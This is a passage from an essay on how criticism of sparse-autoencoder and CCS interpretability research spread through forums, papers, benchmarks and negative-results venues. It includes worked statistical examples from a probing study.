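| Huben, on SAEs | March 2024 | – | – |
| Gurnee, on SAEs | March 2024 | – | – |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, on SAEs | late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
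| Smith and colleagues, on SAEs | March 2025 | – | – |

*A dash means that there was no such version.*

The conferences came three to five months after the papers went online, but the delay hardly mattered because researchers read and responded to the online versions. DeepMind's team announced its change of direction more than three months before Kantamneni and colleagues presented their probing study at ICML in Vancouver.

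Once written, a paper can go online as quickly as a post, so a post saves time mainly because readers expect less of it. Roger's experiments on CCS appeared on a forum in mid-March 2023, and the first critical paper, by Levinstein and Herrmann, came three and a half months later. The gap was longer for SAEs. Huben posted the disappointing Othello result in March 2024. When Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks. The first came about six months after Huben's post, in September 2024, when Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger found that SAE latents separated geographical facts less well than ordinary neurons did. Farrell's team reported its unlearning test in October. Huben's post did not bring an earlier response from the large laboratories, which kept scaling up SAEs during those months.

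Some results would probably not have been published without blogs. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider their findings a good fit for a paper. Korznikov and colleagues still cited their post in 2026, alongside the steering study by Wu and colleagues. The DeepMind paper on CCS had also cited blog posts, and the team gave its estimates of 95% and 70% only in a post.

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) gives examples of what happens when critics lack a good outlet. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher expected no credit for a paper about this and described the error only on Twitter. In deep reinforcement learning, a 2021 paper re-examined more than 16 prominent publications, some of them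 six years old, and concluded that many of the claimed improvements were not real. The 17 months between *Towards Monosemanticity* and DeepMind's announcement were short compared with those six years.

Peer review did not keep weak claims out either. Attention heatmaps appeared in conference papers for about four years before the criticism of 2019. ICLR accepted the CCS paper, but Roger revealed in a forum post that one of its figures used training data. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, conference reviewers have only a few weeks, and NeurIPS, a major conference, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025.

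### A favourable post and an unfavourable paper

The study of 113 datasets began as a much more optimistic forum post. In October 2024, Anthropic published an informal update that reported favourably on SAE probes but used a single dataset. Soon afterwards, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested such probes on more than 60 datasets during a two-week research sprint under Neel Nanda.

The researchers concluded in the post that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools, especially when training data were scarce or badly labelled. SAE probes beat the best of five standard classifiers in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. After the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes beat an ordinary linear probe on more than 40% of the datasets.

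The post was reasonably careful. The researchers chose the best standard classifier after looking at the test scores, which gave the baselines an unfair advantage. They reported that SAE probes also lost by their widest margins when data were scarce. But the probes' 27% win rate is useful only if people can tell in advance when the probes will win.

Suppose an SAE probe and an ordinary probe are equally good at a task, but independent, normally distributed errors give each test score a standard deviation *σ* of 0.02. Someone who looks at both test scores and keeps the higher one will seem to gain, on average,

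*σ / √π = 0.02 / 1.77 ≈ 0.011*

although neither probe is better. To avoid this, the researchers mostly relied on validation scores in the paper. On some of the harder versions of the tasks, these favoured SAE probes for up to 40 of the 113 datasets, but without any gain on average. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that their wins on some very noisy datasets had probably been luck.

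A second apparent advantage came from using each latent's highest value in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers had likewise given the ordinary probe the highest value of each activation separately. A single activation usually has no meaning of its own, so this comparison was less fair than it looks.

Suppose a model represents danger as its first activation minus its second. In one prompt, two words have activations of (3, 0) and (3, 3), so their danger values are 3 and 0. In another, the words have activations of (3, 3) and (0, 0), so both danger values are 0. The ordinary probe uses the highest value of each activation, which is 3 in both prompts, so it can't distinguish them. An SAE latent that computes the difference can, because its highest value is 3 in the dangerous prompt and 0 in the harmless one.

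Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns one list of numbers, *q*, to decide which words matter, and another, *v*, to read them:

*score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v)*

*wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)*

Here *xₜ* stands for the activations on word *t*, and the *w* are attention weights. If *q* and *v* are both (1, −1), the two words in the dangerous prompt get weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is about 2.9. The harmless prompt scores 0. Adding this baseline more than halved the share of datasets on which SAE probes won.

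The third advantage was finding faults in datasets. As a check, Nanda suggested running the ordinary probe over words from a large collection of text, and to the researchers' surprise, it exposed the same punctuation problem as the SAE did.

About four months passed between Anthropic's update and the paper that contradicted it. Publishing on the web made part of the correction easy, because the researchers could retitle their first post and put the new conclusion at the top. Researchers usually can't do this with conference papers. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences have no procedure for attaching a correction.

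On the other hand, if the researchers had waited for the paper, their favourable conclusion would never have circulated. Public discussion doesn't seem to have produced the correction either. The researchers credit their search for stronger baselines and a suggestion from Nanda, their supervisor, and don't mention comments on the first post.

Readers gave more useful feedback after the negative results were published. One pointed out that the researchers had taken activations from the same layer for every task, chosen because the baselines did best there on average. If a model represents a concept cleanly only in some other layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues from the chosen layer, while a probe limited to a few latents can't. A respondent conceded that this could favour ordinary probes but doubted that it made much difference.

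### Who hears about a criticism

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that disputes on blogs and social media depend on an author's personal reach and leave out researchers who don't use those platforms. They also say that researchers can dismiss informal criticism of their flawed paper because the paper, unlike the criticism, has passed peer review. They admit that much of their case rests on anecdotes and personal experience. Several of them have also written refutations of other people's work, so they have an interest in giving refutations more prestige.

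One of their examples, a critique in the online journal *Distill*, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. This is weak evidence about blogs, because *Distill* was peer-reviewed. Critical comments in the *American Economic Review* drew about a tenth as many citations as the papers they criticised, so a more prestigious venue would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it.

The asymmetry was weaker for SAEs than in their examples. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* on its own website, so neither had the advantage of conference acceptance over the critics' posts.

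Popularity still affected which posts people heard. LessWrong's podcast carries readings of every post that moderators have curated and every post with at least 125 points. Going by the forum's index, the Conjecture report, *Towards Monosemanticity* and Lewis Smith's sceptical essay all have enough points. None of the 2024 experimental criticisms do, but neither does OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. DeepMind's announcement went out on the podcast.

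In a discussion under that announcement, a researcher recalled that a group in a 2023 mentoring programme had compared several ways of finding directions in a model's activations. Linear probes were excellent classifiers but poor for steering, while the difference between class averages worked well for both. AxBench showed much the same pattern in 2025. The group had posted its results on the forum two years earlier, but few people noticed them and they had little influence. Their only formal publication was one figure in a longer paper, and the researcher thought a separate paper might have helped.

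Other criticism stayed private, so the forum couldn't help spread it. In the same discussion, Marks regretted leaving objections to the choice of practical tasks in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages".

### Insiders and outsiders

In 2026, Christopher Potts, who helped create AxBench, criticized how the field had treated SAEs. He argued that researchers committed fully to SAEs after the Golden Gate demonstration of May 2024, without much evidence that they were useful, and that most negative evaluations then had little effect. In his view, opinion changed only when influential insiders began to criticize SAEs, and it changed far too abruptly, as if people had given up carpentry on learning that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves. Potts had already said publicly in August 2024 that the field was converging on SAEs too early.

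The dates partly support Potts's account, since opinion visibly shifted 13 months after the first public doubts, when one of the best-known teams made an announcement. Smith and colleagues said that "parallel external work" had contributed to their decision, but of the three projects they named, only AxBench came entirely from outside their team. They did not name Chaudhary and Geiger's paper, an outside result that appeared a month before the unlearning test. That omission is consistent with Potts's account but is weak evidence for it.

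His account fits less well with earlier criticism from insiders. Huben, who co-authored one of the founding SAE papers, and DeepMind's Lewis Smith and Arthur Conmy all published doubts or poor results in 2024. If insider criticism were enough to change opinion, it should have done so that year.

The amount of evidence grew in early 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues had known of two negative results on practical tasks. By the end of March there were at least five, including their own, AxBench and DeepMind's. This timing fits Nanda's explanation in the exchange with Marks, which cited several failed tasks together with known defects such as absorption, though a team naturally prefers to say that evidence persuaded it.

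Readers also had good reason to give more weight to negative results from insiders. Suppose the developers of a rival method have a 60% chance of reporting an SAE failure if SAEs don't work, and a 30% chance if they do. Researchers who want SAEs to succeed might have a 40% chance of reporting one if SAEs don't work, but only a 5% chance if they do. If a reader starts with 50% confidence in SAEs, the rivals' report should lower it to 33%, and the enthusiasts' report should lower it to 11%. Kantamneni and colleagues had wanted SAEs to succeed, while Wu and colleagues proposed a competing method in the AxBench paper. That did not make their experiment worse, but readers who could not check every detail might reasonably have been more cautious about it.

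Judging by what people told Garriga-Alonso, Potts is right that conversation changed abruptly, but published research on SAEs and Anthropic's use of them changed more slowly. Potts adds that the pragmatic strategy DeepMind announced in December 2025 made some people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole. A prominent post reporting that a method did not work as hoped can evidently lead people to conclusions its authors rejected.

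### Exploratory publishing and benchmarks

Anthropic's researchers had a principled reason for publishing striking examples before they had good measurements. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, published by Anthropic on 8 March 2024, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that young sciences depend on qualitative observation. Biologists, for example, discovered cells long before doctors could use white blood cell counts. Researchers in a mature science can often pick one number that distinguishes between two rival theories, but those in a young science may not know which theories to consider, just as no physicist in the 1800s could have explained the Sun's energy by nuclear reactions.

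Olah and Jermyn also warn that a precise measurement is useless if the metric doesn't track the property that matters. In their own team's work on dictionaries of latents, a change to the training looked promising in the summary statistics until someone inspected the latents and found the statistics misleading. DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion about reconstruction error more than a year later.

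Without reliable metrics, Olah and Jermyn look for what they call the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. Hooke's drawings of cells would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first. They concede that researchers can very easily fool themselves this way. Some saliency maps, for example, look highly structured only because the original image is.

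The 2025 experiments on random networks show how serious that problem is for SAEs, because the structure in a readable latent may come from the text. The Golden Gate demonstration was convincing evidence that the latent it used affected the model, but readers could easily take it as evidence that SAEs were the best way to find such a direction.

Potts sympathises with the argument for free exploration but is wary of it. He began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's "Minimalist Program" of 1995 is still called a program after 30 years of intense study. He mainly worries that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in a field without agreed tests. An unknown group with an odd idea can get a hearing by doing well on a benchmark. Without one, well-known groups get attention whatever they do, and everyone else has to justify every assumption. He accepts that benchmarks can also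 encourage people to keep refining old ideas. But his group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and he thinks Anthropic could afford to make a new version every week.

AxBench supports his side. Its result came from a group outside the SAE laboratories but was taken seriously, and DeepMind cited it within about two months. When Arad and colleagues suspected that the test had been unfair to SAEs, they could rerun it with better-chosen latents and show how much the score improved. The impression left by a demonstration can't be corrected that precisely.

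Chanin's audit of SAEBench, however, supports Olah and Jermyn, since researchers had been choosing between designs using tests that often could not detect a scrambled decoder. A benchmark corrects mistakes only if it measures something people want and includes strong alternatives. Exploratory posts and benchmarks are also compatible. When Anthropic published the bridge latent in May 2024, it could have added a comparison with prompting, which would have taken very little extra work.

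### Venues for negative results

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) has given language researchers a place to publish failures since 2020. Its organisers say that the field's focus on improving benchmark scores makes failures hard to publish, so people waste time on ideas that others have already tried. They invite papers about simple baselines that work suspiciously well, which would fit AxBench, and results that change with the random starting weights, which would fit Paulo and Belrose's retrained SAEs. They also invite theoretical reasons why a method should not work, which would fit the DeepMind proof about CCS, but none of these three results appeared at the workshop.

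The workshop has stayed small, with between 15 and 26 entries a year from 2020 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research, and no upward trend. The 2025 programme included an interpretability paper by Mondal and colleagues, who reported that neurons specific to one language do not help a model transfer what it has learned to another language. Publishing at the workshop is no faster than at an ordinary conference. For the 2026 workshop, authors had to submit by 1 June for a meeting in late October.

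There seems to be no study of whether the workshop has changed what researchers believe or cite, and such a study would be difficult. The workshop's first six editions contain just over 100 papers, barely the number of failed replications that Clark and colleagues thought necessary, and many of them don't refute a particular earlier result. For 2026 the organisers planned to ask authors to name the paper that reported the original positive result, and to hold joint discussions with its authors, which would at least ensure that they hear the case against their claim.

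Schaeffer and colleagues want a more prominent venue for criticism, a peer-reviewed track for refutations at the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers whose paper is criticised would take part in the review, and researchers could also submit criticisms of their own work. The proposal uses the word "refutations" rather than "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible even when its interpretation is wrong. With SAEs, for example, anyone can reproduce the readable latents, and the dispute is about what they are good for. Such a track would be slower than a forum, but it could reach people who don't read forums.

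### Separating format from evidence

The critiques that changed the most minds had several advantages. The DeepMind work on CCS included a proof and experiments on a large model, came from a famous laboratory, and appeared as both a paper and a post. Roger and Emmons had less evidence, were less well known, and published only on a forum. We therefore can't tell whether the same proof would have persuaded people if an unknown blogger had posted it, or whether Emmons's argument would have ended the enthusiasm for CCS if DeepMind had made it.

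Comparing the three episodes doesn't solve this. The attention debate was mainly in papers, but it also concerned an older practice with many more users, including doctors and lawyers who had never heard of the forums. In the reversal by Kantamneni and colleagues, the authors and topic stayed the same, but the evidence changed along with the format. A forum could test the effect of reputation by hiding the authors' names on a random half of new research posts for a week and comparing the votes.

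The record also leaves out criticisms that nobody took up. Readers learned of the 2023 steering comparison because someone who had worked on it mentioned it two years later in a comment on an already famous post. The same forums may contain other correct criticisms that no one has mentioned since.
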